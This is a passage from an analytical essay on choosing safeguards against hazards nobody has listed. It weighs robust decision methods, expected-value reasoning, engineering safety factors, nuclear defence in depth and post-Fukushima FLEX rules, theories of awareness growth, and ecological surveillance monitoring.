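The economist Herbert Simon defended satisficing as a way to search. Someone selling a house might take the first offer above a set price, because waiting for a better one has a cost. Mogensen and Thorstad think this fails to justify RDM's rule, since the analyst compares options that are all available at once. A weaker defence is that the line between optimising and satisficing hardly matters. Benham, in *Reply to Comment by C. B. Chapman*, imagines a manager who learns that finding the best plan would be expensive and settles for one within 5% of it. Benham considers it "a ticklish point" whether this manager is optimising or satisficing.

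Mogensen and Thorstad find a better defence in voting theory, treating each probability distribution in the set as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, every voter backs only its favourite option, as in a plurality election. Under robust satisficing, every voter backs all the options it finds acceptable, as in *approval voting*.

Plurality elections are vulnerable to vote-splitting. If 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if the ballot offers two similar mixtures and their supporters divide evenly, the tax wins with 40% to each mixture's 30%. With approval voting, most supporters of one mixture would also approve the other, so the tax would not win in this way.

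The company could face the same problem. G was best for 75% of the values of p. If four suppliers offered nearly identical versions of G, each best for an equal part of that 75%, each would get about 19% of the vote and T would win with 25%. Suppose instead that each voter approves every safeguard with an expected loss of at most 10. Voters who put p at 0.45 or less approve T, and those who put it at about 0.75 or less approve each version of G, so a version of G wins however many there are. This matters because people can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

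The defence works only if the standard of acceptability is fixed. RDM analysts often use regret, which depends on the other options available, so adding an option can make a previously losing one come out best. Lempert and colleagues favour regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard matters more, especially when the aim is to prevent catastrophe. If the Earth became uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case the regret would be zero.

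But a fixed standard still has to be chosen. If voters approved only expected losses of at most 5, T would get 20% approval and G 12.5%. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may be better than plurality voting but not the best system, and that some of its rivals need no standard of acceptability.

### The number the company would have to defend

A probabilist can justify the generic safeguard, G, without robust decision-making or info-gap theory. G has the lower expected loss exactly when the expected value of x is more than half that of r. If r is 0.10, G is better when the expected number of unlisted incidents is above 0.05 a year.

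That threshold assumes that G blocks 60% of unlisted incidents. More generally, G is worth choosing if it would block more than 0.03 unlisted incidents a year, or about one every 33 years, because it lets through 0.03 more listed ones a year than T. If G blocks only 30% of unlisted incidents, x has to exceed 0.10. The threshold also depends on how bad the incidents are. If an unlisted incident costs ten times as much as a listed one, and G blocks 60%, the threshold falls to 0.005, or one incident in 200 years.

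The record of rockets and reactors, one possible source for x, would put it at about 0.40, eight times the threshold. Someone who gave that figure only a one in eight chance of applying, and otherwise expected no unlisted incidents, would still expect 0.05 a year, which is the threshold. A manager who picks T on these grounds therefore has to be more than 87% sure that the historical record is irrelevant, which is a lot of confidence even though 0.40 is probably too high.

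An older company could count its past incidents from hazards that were not on its list at the time. But companies add such hazards to the list afterwards, so the past rate may overstate the current rate of incidents from unlisted hazards, unless a design change has introduced new hazards.

The team could also ask experts. They cannot assess hazards that nobody has described, but they may have a view on how often teams like this one miss something. They will probably disagree, and averaging their answers can misrepresent them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that can be applied to two safety barriers. One expert thinks each barrier has a one in three chance of failing, the other thinks two in three, and both think the failures are independent. Averaging their answers gives each barrier a 1/2 chance of failing and gives a 5/18 chance that both fail. If the failures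 were independent, the chance that both fail would be 1/4, so the averages imply a link between the failures that neither expert believes in.

The team cannot derive the number from its ignorance either. Suppose it knows only that unlisted incidents happen between once every 5 years and once every 100 years. If it treats every yearly rate from 0.01 to 0.20 as equally likely, the expected value of x is 0.105, and G is better. If it treats every waiting time from 5 to 100 years as equally likely, the expected value is about 0.03, and T is better. The two ranges are equivalent, and the team has no reason to spread its uncertainty evenly over one rather than the other.

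Advocates of robust methods take such results as proof that nobody can defend the number. In their 2003 monograph, Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote that there is "simply no way of knowing the likelihood of the key events" that shape the long-term future. *Uncertainty and decision making in climate change economics* makes the more moderate claim that expected utility may have limited value for climate policy because the uncertainties are hard to express as probabilities.

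A probabilist can reply that the team only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.05, not its exact value. Some robust methods similarly require less information about probabilities. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's reservoirs in which Brown and colleagues first worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the water supply too unreliable. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the climate was to be "too dry" in this sense, instead of forecasting it in detail.

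Such a division puts mild and severe shortages together, a drawback Helgeson notes. This could be a serious mistake for the company. If x has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 1, it is probably below the threshold, but its expected value is 0.10, so G is better.

The team would have less to defend if it used a set of probabilities. If r is 0.10, Γ-minimax picks G whenever the highest expected value of x in the set is above 0.05. The team would then have to show only that the evidence does not rule out such a value, rather than that it is the best estimate. For most complex systems, the evidence probably does not rule it out. But the burden is lighter because Γ-minimax judges each option by its worst expected outcome across the set, and someone who rejects that degree of caution can accept the same set and still choose T.

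### Results in practice

A good track record could settle the dispute, but none of these methods has one for long-term decisions. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the claim that RDM leads to better decisions "must be empirically tested". Mogensen and Thorstad note that studies so far look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools, because the long-run outcomes are not yet known. Ordinary forecasting has often failed under deep uncertainty, but that isn't evidence that RDM is better than other alternatives.

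One simulation study gives some support for robust methods, but only within a model whose workings the researchers knew. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) modelled a small-scale version of the problem, a lake that can absorb pollution up to an unknown point and may then change irreversibly. It compared expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust approaches. The robust approaches led to similar choices, which could be preferable to the optimal strategy if the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough options.

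Expected value has no long-run record in such cases either, and Broome's argument for it rests on axioms rather than results. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing must also come mainly from intuitions about how to choose. At the threshold rate, the company would have one unlisted incident every twenty years on average, so it might not know even after several decades whether it had bought the right safeguard.

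## The engineering view: margins and layers justified without a decision theory

Engineers used generic safeguards long before Robust Decision Making or info-gap theory existed. Sven Ove Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) traces the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858, and builders had probably been adding spare strength to houses since the first ones were built. Engineers justify such measures by the chance that their calculations are wrong, usually without any formal rule for choosing between options.

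### Four common practices

Hansson, a philosopher of technology, describes four practices that many fields of engineering share:

- *Inherently safe design* removes a danger instead of enclosing it. A chemical engineer who runs a reaction at low pressure does not need a vessel that can withstand high pressure.
- *Safety factors* give a structure spare strength. With a factor of 2, a bridge can carry twice the greatest load that its designers expect.
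- *Negative feedback* makes a system shut itself down when a part fails or the operator loses control. A dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep.
- *Independent barriers* stand one behind another, so that each can still work if the one before it fails.

Sweden's plan for burying nuclear waste relies on three barriers. A copper canister holds the waste, a layer of clay protects the canister and filters any leak, and deep rock surrounds both. Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA), which estimates how likely each chain of failures is, would not normally call for all three. Hansson defends having all three by arguing that the canister might fail for a reason nobody included in the calculation.

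The four practices differ in how wide a range of hazards they cover. Replacing a flammable material targets fire, whereas lowering the pressure leaves less energy to escape whatever goes wrong. Automatic shutdown works only if the system has a safe state to go to. A stopped train is usually safe, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. At Fukushima in March 2011, the fuel in the three running reactors overheated even though they had shut down automatically as intended.

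### What a safety factor protects against

Structural engineers often apply separate factors to load and strength. In the simple version that Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give, a design passes if

S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

where S is the load, R is the strength, and the two factors are at least 1. The engineer usually starts from pessimistic values, such as a load that 95% of loads stay below and a strength that 95% of samples exceed. Suppose these are 100 and 200 kilonewtons, with factors of 1.5 and 1.25. The engineer compares 150 with 160, and the design passes. With a strength of 180 it would fail, although 180 is well above the load.

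Standard accounts of structural mechanics list five things that safety factors compensate for: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but they rarely have enough data on extreme values. Two probability curves may fit the same test results yet differ greatly for the very weak samples that cause collapses.

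The other three concern mistakes in the theory or in how engineers apply it. Hansson points out that a calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He therefore holds that making a design safer means guarding against uncertainty as well as reducing estimated risk. Uncertainty, in his usage, includes cases where the possible outcomes themselves are unknown. *Principles of engineering safety* (Niklas Möller and Hansson, 2008) extends this argument to engineering practice in general. It lists 24 principles, grouped into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards, and holds that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain important features of them.

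A safety factor covers many possible causes of failure, but usually only one type of failure. One factor may protect a beam against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads. Extra steel might also help against a type of failure nobody has thought of, but engineers cannot count on that.

Someone who believes in maximising expected value can still use safety factors. Clausen and Cantwell treat them as methods for reaching decisions, not as standards of what makes a decision right. Their example is the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule reflects how fast people react, how well brakes work and how much people want to arrive on time, so drivers do not have to calculate any of this. Two seconds would leave too little margin for slow reactions, and four would be unnecessary because three is safe enough,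 which makes the rule a form of satisficing applied to safety alone.

Some safety factors have much less evidence behind them than the three-second rule, which millions of drivers have tested. To set a safe dose of a chemical, toxicologists often take the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals, divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and divide by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. A harmless dose of 50 milligrams in mice becomes 0.5 milligrams for people. Both factors of 10 are conventions rather than worst-case estimates. Clausen and Cantwell note that better data might call for a factor above 10 if they showed that people were far more sensitive than the animals.

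Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both PRA and safety factors. PRA is good for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, while safety factors deal with dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

### Structuralists and rationalists

In *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, Drouin (2016) traces the idea of defence in depth to the trenches of the First World War. American regulators applied it to reactors in the 1950s, and in 1967 one of them described three lines of defence. Operators should build and run the plant well enough that accidents rarely start, install systems that keep mishaps from growing, and limit the escape of radioactive material if those systems fail.

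As PRA improved, regulators had to decide whether it should override the older approach. Two answers appear in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards with a paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues attached.

*Structuralists* ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" about each layer and require a backup for it. They do not need to know why the layer would fail, so the question covers both listed and unlisted causes. A plant must have a containment building and an emergency plan, no matter how unlikely people think it is to need them.

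*Rationalists* set numerical limits on risk and use PRA to check that the plant meets them. They then consider what the analysis may have got wrong or left out, and add layers to compensate. A very uncertain analysis calls for more layers than a reliable one.

The two views can differ over whether a reactor needs a containment building. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years, a containment that fails in half of those accidents is generally enough to meet the NRC's goal for early deaths among the public. Under the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' proposal, regulators would also limit the uncertainty in the estimated frequency of large early releases, and require a better containment if the uncertainty were too great. But the committee admits that a strict rationalist could conceivably approve a plant with no containment.

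Rationalists do better with gaps they know about. Fire analyses at the time covered damage to cables but left out the effects of smoke, so the committee would require barriers against smoke without calculating their benefit. If no one has noticed a gap, a rationalist cannot know where to add a layer. The committee suggests setting strict limits on the uncertainty that PRA can measure, to leave room for some that it cannot measure, and concedes that this takes considerable judgement.

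The structuralist approach also has a flaw. Regulators who thought about systems separately missed some serious accident scenarios until PRA, which analyzes specific accidents, revealed them. In one of these, coolant from the high-pressure reactor bursts into low-pressure pipes outside the containment building, so the building, a generic safeguard, cannot hold it.

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise, with structuralist rules for the main lines of defence and rationalist rules for the details. They expected the rationalist view to be the stronger theoretical foundation once probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) could model most of what matters. For unlisted hazards, the structuralists have the better argument, because nobody can check how much a model has left out.

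American regulation has since moved towards the rationalists. One set of licensing rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth*, requires layers "to compensate for uncertainties in the analysis". In July 2026 the NRC proposed broader changes that could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

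Under the proposal, regulators would sort events by expected frequency. For some events, according to the NRC's public meeting slides, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), analysts would assume that all equipment works unless the event itself disables it. That assumption is nearly the opposite of the structuralist question. Another category, presumably the rarest events, would get "no regulatory treatment" unless a regulation specifically requires it. Underestimating an event's frequency could therefore reduce public protection. The NRC planned to publish the final rule in December 2026.

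### Portable backup equipment after Fukushima

The March 2011 earthquake cut off Fukushima's outside power, and the plant's emergency diesel generators started normally. About 40 minutes later a tsunami more than 14 metres high flooded the site. Five of the six reactors lost all AC power, and two of them soon lost DC power as well. According to the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), operators lost the ability to cool Unit 1 after several hours, Unit 3 after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 70.

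American plants already had emergency strategies developed after the September 2001 attacks, but these assumed damage to part of a single reactor. The tsunami had disabled several safety functions at several reactors. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

The American nuclear industry proposed a remedy called FLEX (Diverse and Flexible Mitigation Capability), and in March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to develop such strategies. They have three phases. Staff first keep the fuel cool with equipment already installed at the plant, then bring in portable equipment, such as pumps, from elsewhere on the site. Finally, supplies from off-site keep the cooling going indefinitely.

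The current regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires planners to assume that the plant has no alternating current and no normal access to the *ultimate heat sink*, the river, lake or sea that carries away its heat. The regulation is about natural disasters, but planners need not say which disaster caused the loss. A portable pump can replace a fixed one whether a flood, an ice storm or a saboteur disabled the fixed one. FLEX can be generic because its designers worked from the few functions that a reactor must keep, such as cooling, instead of the many causes that might interrupt them.

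FLEX still relies on several assumptions. The first phase depends on installed equipment working, and the regulation assumes the loss of alternating current only, although Fukushima lost direct current too. Staff have to reach the portable equipment and connect it in time, and outside help has to arrive. The portable equipment also has to survive, but plants must give it reasonable protection only against natural events no more severe than those the plant was designed to withstand. A larger flood could therefore make the portable pumps necessary and also destroy them.

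The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, raised this problem in a 2014 briefing to the NRC. It wanted plants to store the equipment where a single event was less likely to destroy it along with everything else, and to buy pumps that work at both high and low reactor pressure. It also complained that optimistic assumptions had turned events beyond the design basis into "barely beyond design basis" ones. NRC staff accepted that some plants might also need strategies for particular events.

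The NRC ordered FLEX because of the uncertainties about extreme external events, even though it thought a sequence of events like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States and that operating plants posed no imminent threat. It called the measures necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The NRC is normally legally required to show that the benefits of a new requirement justify its cost, but not if adequate protection depends on it. It could therefore act without estimating how often such events would happen, the kind of number that the company choosing between safeguards T and G could not supply.

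The NRC applied this structuralist reasoning only after an accident had shown what could happen. Anyone could have asked before 2011 what would happen at a plant if all its reactors lost power together. Defence in depth does not by itself lead people to ask "what if?" about the right things.

No good public figure exists for what FLEX cost. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), which turned the order into a general rule, puts the rule's cost at $7.2 million, or about $110,000 a site. That estimate excludes what plants had already spent to comply with the order. The NRC estimated that an earlier draft, which would also have made plants address new assessments of external hazards, would cost about $141 million. The commissioners passed the final rule three to two, and the dissenters argued that it left out key elements, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC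 Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

### When to stop, and at what cost

The engineering argument gives no way to determine how many safeguards are enough. If a third barrier is justified because the analysis may be wrong, the same reasoning seems to support a fourth, since an analysis that finds three sufficient may also be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues admit that neither structuralists nor rationalists can reliably tell when a plant has enough layers. Informed people have to discuss the risks and agree. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had blocked sensible changes, and that such concerns had delayed rules for digital control systems.

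Some plants use a simple rule to decide how much redundancy they need. According to an article in NEI Magazine, managers at Palo Verde in Arizona count the independent ways of performing each safety function. If N are enough to do the job, they require at least N + 1 and normally aim for N + 2. The rule is easy to apply, but it is a convention, with no explanation of why one spare is enough.

Common-cause failures provide a partial reason to stop adding barriers. Suppose each barrier has a 1% chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1% chance that one event defeats all of them. A single barrier fails about 1.1% of the time. A second cuts the risk to 0.11%, but a third only reduces it to 0.10%. After two barriers, the money is better spent on making them less alike or moving one elsewhere. An engineer can often tell that this point is near without exact figures.

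Extra safeguards can also create hazards, because they add parts that can fail and procedures that staff can get wrong. The 2012 order gave plant operators who thought a requirement would harm safety 20 days to tell the NRC and, if possible, propose another way to achieve the same aim. This provision deals only with harm that someone can foresee. Inherently safe design is less open to the objection because it often leaves the plant with less equipment.

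A safeguard may also make people careless about other precautions. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded. People therefore believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Some 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912. Drivers have similarly driven faster or braked later in cars with better brakes. Hansson answers that improving an early barrier never justifies weakening a later one. A regulator can enforce that for lifeboats, but has less control over how fast people drive.

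The most difficult objection is that the money could do more good against known risks. Hansson imagines a ship whose designers calculate that it will almost certainly not sink, so lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved. The same money would save many more people elsewhere. He would install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation might be wrong and the error could be disastrous.

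His reply works if errors are common enough. Suppose the designers put the chance of sinking at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that their analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is one in ten. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and the cost per life saved falls from a billion dollars to about ten million. But if the chance of a bad mistake is only one in a million, the cost falls by just 9%. The engineer who insists on lifeboats is therefore making a rough judgement about how often such analyses fail. Judging by the record of the Space Shuttle, they fail fairly often for complex new systems.

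### Comparing one generic safeguard with another

Engineers still need a way to choose among generic safeguards. Another article in NEI Magazine calls for a more objective measure of defence in depth, even if it cannot be fully quantitative. Robustness analysis could help, because an analyst can vary the demands on a safeguard without listing everything that might cause them.

Suppose a plant's batteries can keep its fuel cool for 8 hours after it loses alternating current. The plant can store portable pumps in a shed beside the reactor, where staff need 2 hours to connect them but a flood above 6 metres would ruin them, or on a hill that no flood reaches, in which case staff need 5 hours. Debris, darkness or a shortage of staff may delay the work in either case.

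| Where the pumps are | Conditions under which cooling fails |
|---|---|
| Shed | Flood above 6 metres, or delay over 6 hours |
| Hill | Delay over 3 hours |
| Both | Delay over 6 hours, or flood above 6 metres with delay over 3 hours |

Neither store is better in every case. Only the pumps on the hill help in an 8-metre flood with a 1-hour delay, and only those in the shed help in a 2-metre flood with a 5-hour delay. To choose, managers have to judge whether high floods are a greater worry than long delays, but they do not have to know what cut off the power.

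The table also shows that a plant with both stores is vulnerable to a flood above 6 metres combined with a delay of more than 3 hours. This combination is more probable than it may look, because a high flood is likely to block roads and keep staff away. A real plant would face many more conditions, and an RDM analyst could use scenario discovery to find the dangerous combinations. An info-gap analyst could report how much delay each arrangement tolerates, which without a high flood is 6 hours for the shed and 3 for the hill.

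All these figures assume that the batteries work. The tsunami disabled them early on at two of the Fukushima reactors. If the event does the same here, the pumps may arrive too late from either store, and an analyst who varied only the flood and the delay would miss this.

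## Whether robustness to foreseen conditions protects against unforeseen ones

An analyst who varied only the flood and the delay would not have noticed the risk to the plant's batteries. All the formal frameworks covered so far share this limit, because an analyst can score an option only under conditions that someone has described. In a review of methods for conservation decisions, McCarthy found that the vast majority account only for uncertainties people already know about.

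Anyone who appeals to robustness to justify protection against unlisted hazards must therefore also assume that options that do acceptably under foreseen conditions tend to withstand unforeseen ones. Without this assumption, a high robustness score gives no reason to expect protection from anything the analyst left out.

### A premise with few defenders

Mogensen and Thorstad mention the premise in a footnote, as one way to motivate robust satisficing for people who know that they are unaware of some possibilities, but they add, "We are not sure whether we would like to endorse this argument ourselves." They also find no clear evidence that researchers on deep uncertainty rely on it. Those researchers mostly try to reduce unawareness. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote in 2003 that nobody can determine in advance every factor that may matter, and they expected users to add futures and strategies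 as they learned more. Each addition brings an unlisted hazard into the analysis but does nothing about the hazards still missing from it.

The company's choice between T and G shows how the bridging premise can fail. When the team varied only the rate of listed incidents, T tolerated a rate four times as high as G did. The premise implies that T should also protect better against unlisted hazards, but T blocks none of them. Its designers fitted it closely to the listed hazards, which is why it scores well on those and is useless against the others. Similarly, a curve that passes through every point in the data can predict new points badly.

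The premise might still hold for some kinds of option. Economists and philosophers who study unawareness have looked for principles that could identify them.

### Beliefs about "something else"

Some theories address how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a team thinks the next accident at its plant has a 60% chance of being a fire and a 40% chance of being a flood. It then learns about corrosion and gives it 20%. Fire and flood split the remaining 80% in the same 60:40 ratio, so they get 48% and 32%. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) deals with the harder case in which someone becomes aware of a possibility and receives evidence about it at the same time, as when an accident reveals the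 hazard that caused it. The rule it proposes, *extended Bayesianism*, is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating when the person does not become aware of any new possibility.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether people should make such conservative changes when they encounter a new idea. Safety engineers have reason to doubt it, because a team that discovers corrosion may also realise that its inspections are poor. That could make a floodgate failure seem more likely without affecting the risk of fire, so the old ratio between the two probabilities would no longer be right.

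Whichever rule is correct, the team can apply it only after the discovery, and the company has to buy a safeguard before then. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom Mogensen and Thorstad cite, argues that unawareness requires only trivial changes to the Bayesian rules for what someone should believe at a given time. He may well be right about consistency. But a team that has perfectly consistent beliefs about the hazards it knows, and chooses the safeguard with the lowest expected loss, would still buy T, because it can't learn from consistency which hazards are missing from its list.

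*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) starts from the puzzle that people apparently learn which situations are likely to surprise them, even though nobody controls what they are unaware of and each discovery comes as a surprise. For example, an engineer expects more surprises from a new type of reactor than from a household boiler.

The obvious way to use such knowledge is to add a catch-all entry, "something else", to the list of possibilities. The company's x, the rate of unlisted incidents, is such an entry. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* rejects an argument it describes as widely believed, that catch-alls are defective and orthodox Bayesianism therefore cannot cope with growing awareness. De Canson describes awareness growth as an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart. On this view the team's "something else" already included corrosion,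 and the team later learned to distinguish it from the rest.

To calculate an expected value, the team needs a probability for the catch-all and an estimate of how well each option would do if "something else" happened. Bordley (1993) points out in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* that analysts commonly assume every option would do equally well. The catch-all then cancels out, and only the foreseen events affect the ranking. A team that ignores x makes this assumption, perhaps without noticing.

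Bordley, who worked at General Motors' research laboratories, suggests treating an unforeseen event like the foreseen events it most resembles. The analyst ranks the characteristics of events by how much they affect the outcome, then finds the foreseen events that match the unforeseen one on the most important of these. The analyst then assigns each option its average result under those foreseen events. Only unforeseen events that resemble no foreseen event still cancel out.

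Suppose fire has a probability of 0.5 and flood 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for unforeseen events. Half of that 0.2 covers events that resemble fire, and half covers events that resemble fire and flood equally. If we reassign this probability to the foreseen events according to resemblance, fire's weight rises to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.65, and flood's rises to 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. The calculation then has no separate term for unforeseen events, and the foreseen ones count for more.

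Bordley thus makes the bridging premise an explicit assumption. He admits that it has obvious counterexamples but calls it "not an unreasonable rule of thumb". A careless analyst could easily misuse it. If the company's team decided that unlisted incidents resemble listed ones in every important way, it would conclude that T blocks 90% of the unlisted ones and G blocks 60%, and it would choose T however large x was.

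The assumption is safest when an option's result depends only on characteristics that the unforeseen event shares with foreseen ones. T removes particular causes, and an unlisted hazard usually has a different cause. G acts on what happens afterwards, which may be the same for listed and unlisted hazards.

### Precaution for people who expect bad surprises

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, argue that someone who has discovered missing possibilities before has inductive grounds to think that more are missing now. For some actions, though, people may judge from past experience that they understand the consequences well enough to have considered everything relevant.

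If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks makes poorly understood options look better than they are. Grant and Quiggin propose to correct this with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that excludes some options before anyone calculates expected values. People cannot justify the heuristic with their own model, because in that model departing from the option with the highest expected value can never raise expected value and may lower it. The argument for the heuristic is that a fully informed outsider would see people do better on average by following it.

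Grant and Quiggin's strong version of the precautionary principle excludes every option open to bad surprises, but it applies only when a secure option exists, meaning one that is not open to surprises. This requirement is meant to avoid the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that strong precaution can forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. But the strong version is still too cautious. In their main example, someone can approve a project, reject it, or first pay for a study that would reveal any serious hazard. The strong version forbids even the study, because its cost would be wasted if it revealed a hazard and the project had to be cancelled.

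Grant and Quiggin therefore offer a modified version, which also allows an option open to surprises if a fallback limits the damage. Suppose the project appears worth 10 and the study costs 2. The decision-maker gains 8 if there is no surprise, and cancels the project and loses 2 if there is a bad one. If a bad surprise is less likely than not, the expected gain is more than 3, whereas rejecting the project at once gains nothing. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified version does better than the strong version whenever the chance of a bad surprise is below one half and the loss under the fallback is smaller than the gain without a surprise.

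This argument supports a halt switch without relying on a robustness score. If operators can stop a process and lose only a day's output, they have limited the loss without predicting what will go wrong. The argument is better than a general appeal to robustness, but it assumes that the fallback works against surprises. In the example, the study always reveals the serious hazard and cancelling always avoids it. A real surprise might disable the switch or do its damage before anyone thinks of using it.

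Grant and Quiggin's proof also requires the chance of a bad surprise to be below one half, even though they say that induction from past surprises does not supply well-defined probabilities. They think a chance that low is more or less part of the meaning of "surprise". That assumption is reasonable for a mature industry, but less so for a technology whose every new version has surprised its makers.

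The company's secure option is to shut the system down. Neither T nor G is secure, and G is not a fallback because it lets through 40% of unlisted incidents at full cost. Grant and Quiggin's principle supports adding a way to stop the system, but not preferring G to T.

The precautionary principle may have more effect on who has to look for hazards. A developer who keeps the profits while other people suffer the damage has little reason to pay for a study that might end the project. A regulator who rejects any project without a study gives the developer a reason to pay for one. Grant and Quiggin regard this shift in the burden of proof as the principle's main use in public decisions.

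### Shared consequences and separate causes

The bridging premise is most plausible when a safeguard acts on a consequence that many hazards share. Pressure in a steam boiler can rise because the burner sticks, an outlet blocks or a gauge misreads. A relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the cause. Suppose the listed causes would produce at most 3 kilograms of excess steam a second, and the valve can release 5. Engineers can test the valve at 4 or 5 without knowing what would produce so much steam, and the result applies to any unlisted cause that produces no more than the tested amount.

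The premise that robustness to foreseen conditions protects against unforeseen ones is weak for safeguards that act on causes, because success against many versions of one cause is hardly evidence of success against another. For example, a spare gauge may pass every test engineers can devise for faulty gauges and still do nothing about a blocked outlet.

This difference affects what an analyst should vary. Results from varying how often burners stick and gauges misread apply only to those faults, while results from varying the flow of steam also apply to unlisted faults that act by changing that flow. Info-gap theory and Robust Decision Making work with either choice, so the protection against unlisted hazards comes from the engineer's knowledge of how the boiler works.

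Even the relief valve can fail to protect the boiler. An unlisted hazard could produce more steam than the valve can release, corrosion could weaken the boiler until it bursts below the set pressure, or mineral deposits could jam the valve. The engineer has replaced an open-ended list of causes with a shorter list of such failures. That list may also be incomplete, but it is easier to check than everything that might happen to a boiler, because engineers can take a valve apart.

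Safety teams are more likely to think of a new hazard if it resembles the ones they know, so the hazards they miss will more often work in an unfamiliar way. A generic safeguard therefore probably blocks a larger share of listed hazards than of unlisted ones. In the company's example, G blocks 60% of both, which may be too high for the unlisted ones.

### Monitoring for unknown threats

Ecologists have tried to calculate the value of preparing for unlisted hazards. A park manager can pay for targeted monitoring, to answer a particular question about a known threat, or for surveillance, which records many things in case something alarming turns up. *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, 2010) gives examples in which surveillance helped. Officials in Tasmania had counted mammals by spotlight every year since 1975. When a facial tumour disease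 appeared in Tasmanian devils, researchers could use those counts to connect it with a fall in numbers, without waiting for a new study. In the eastern United States, property owners first noticed a disease that was killing bats, and existing surveys then showed how far it had spread. In most of the paper's examples, surveillance confirmed an existing suspicion.

Their model gives the expected benefit of dividing a budget between the two kinds of monitoring:

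V = R × [1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] − f × C × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first part covers known threats. R is the gain from managing them better, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that targeted monitoring and surveillance, respectively, provide the information needed to do so. The second part covers unforeseen threats. Such a threat emerges with probability f and costs C if nobody detects it, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that targeted monitoring and surveillance, respectively, detect it. The values of p and q rise with spending.

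If the whole budget must go to one kind of monitoring, surveillance is better when

p₂ − p₁ > (R / fC) × (q₁ − q₂)

Its advantage in detecting unforeseen threats has to outweigh its disadvantage with known ones, given the stakes in each case.

Wintle and colleagues illustrate the model with a threatened insect that has about 200 colonies. Better management would add 10 colonies, and an unforeseen disaster, with a probability of 0.01, would destroy 100. With a budget of $100,000, targeted monitoring has a 0.8 chance of achieving the management gain, and surveillance has a chance of about 0.3. Surveillance is better at detecting unforeseen threats, but has only about a 0.05 chance of doing so. Spending the whole budget on targeted monitoring yields 7.0 colonies on average, compared with 2.05 for surveillance. The best plan is to spend 57% on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance.

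That result does not seem to support surveillance as preparation for the unknown, because nearly all of surveillance's value in this example comes from known threats. The expected loss from unforeseen disasters is 0.01 × 100, or one colony, so a 5% chance of detection saves at most 0.05 colonies. Surveillance can add up to 0.6 colonies by helping with known threats when targeted monitoring fails.

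Wintle and colleagues conclude that surveillance may be defensible if it is more likely than targeted monitoring to discover or confirm something previously unknown, and if the expected benefits of such a discovery are substantially higher than those of well-planned targeted monitoring. They say these conditions are not easily met, and they found no monitoring programme whose managers had explicitly made this argument.

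The study appears in debates about info-gap theory, but its model maximises expected value. Wintle and colleagues recommend info-gap only as one of several ways to check how far the answer depends on uncertain figures. The most uncertain are f, C and the two values of p, which they call "the parameters of surprise". They argue that although nobody can predict the next new wildlife disease, managers can estimate f to within a factor of ten from records of how often such diseases have appeared.

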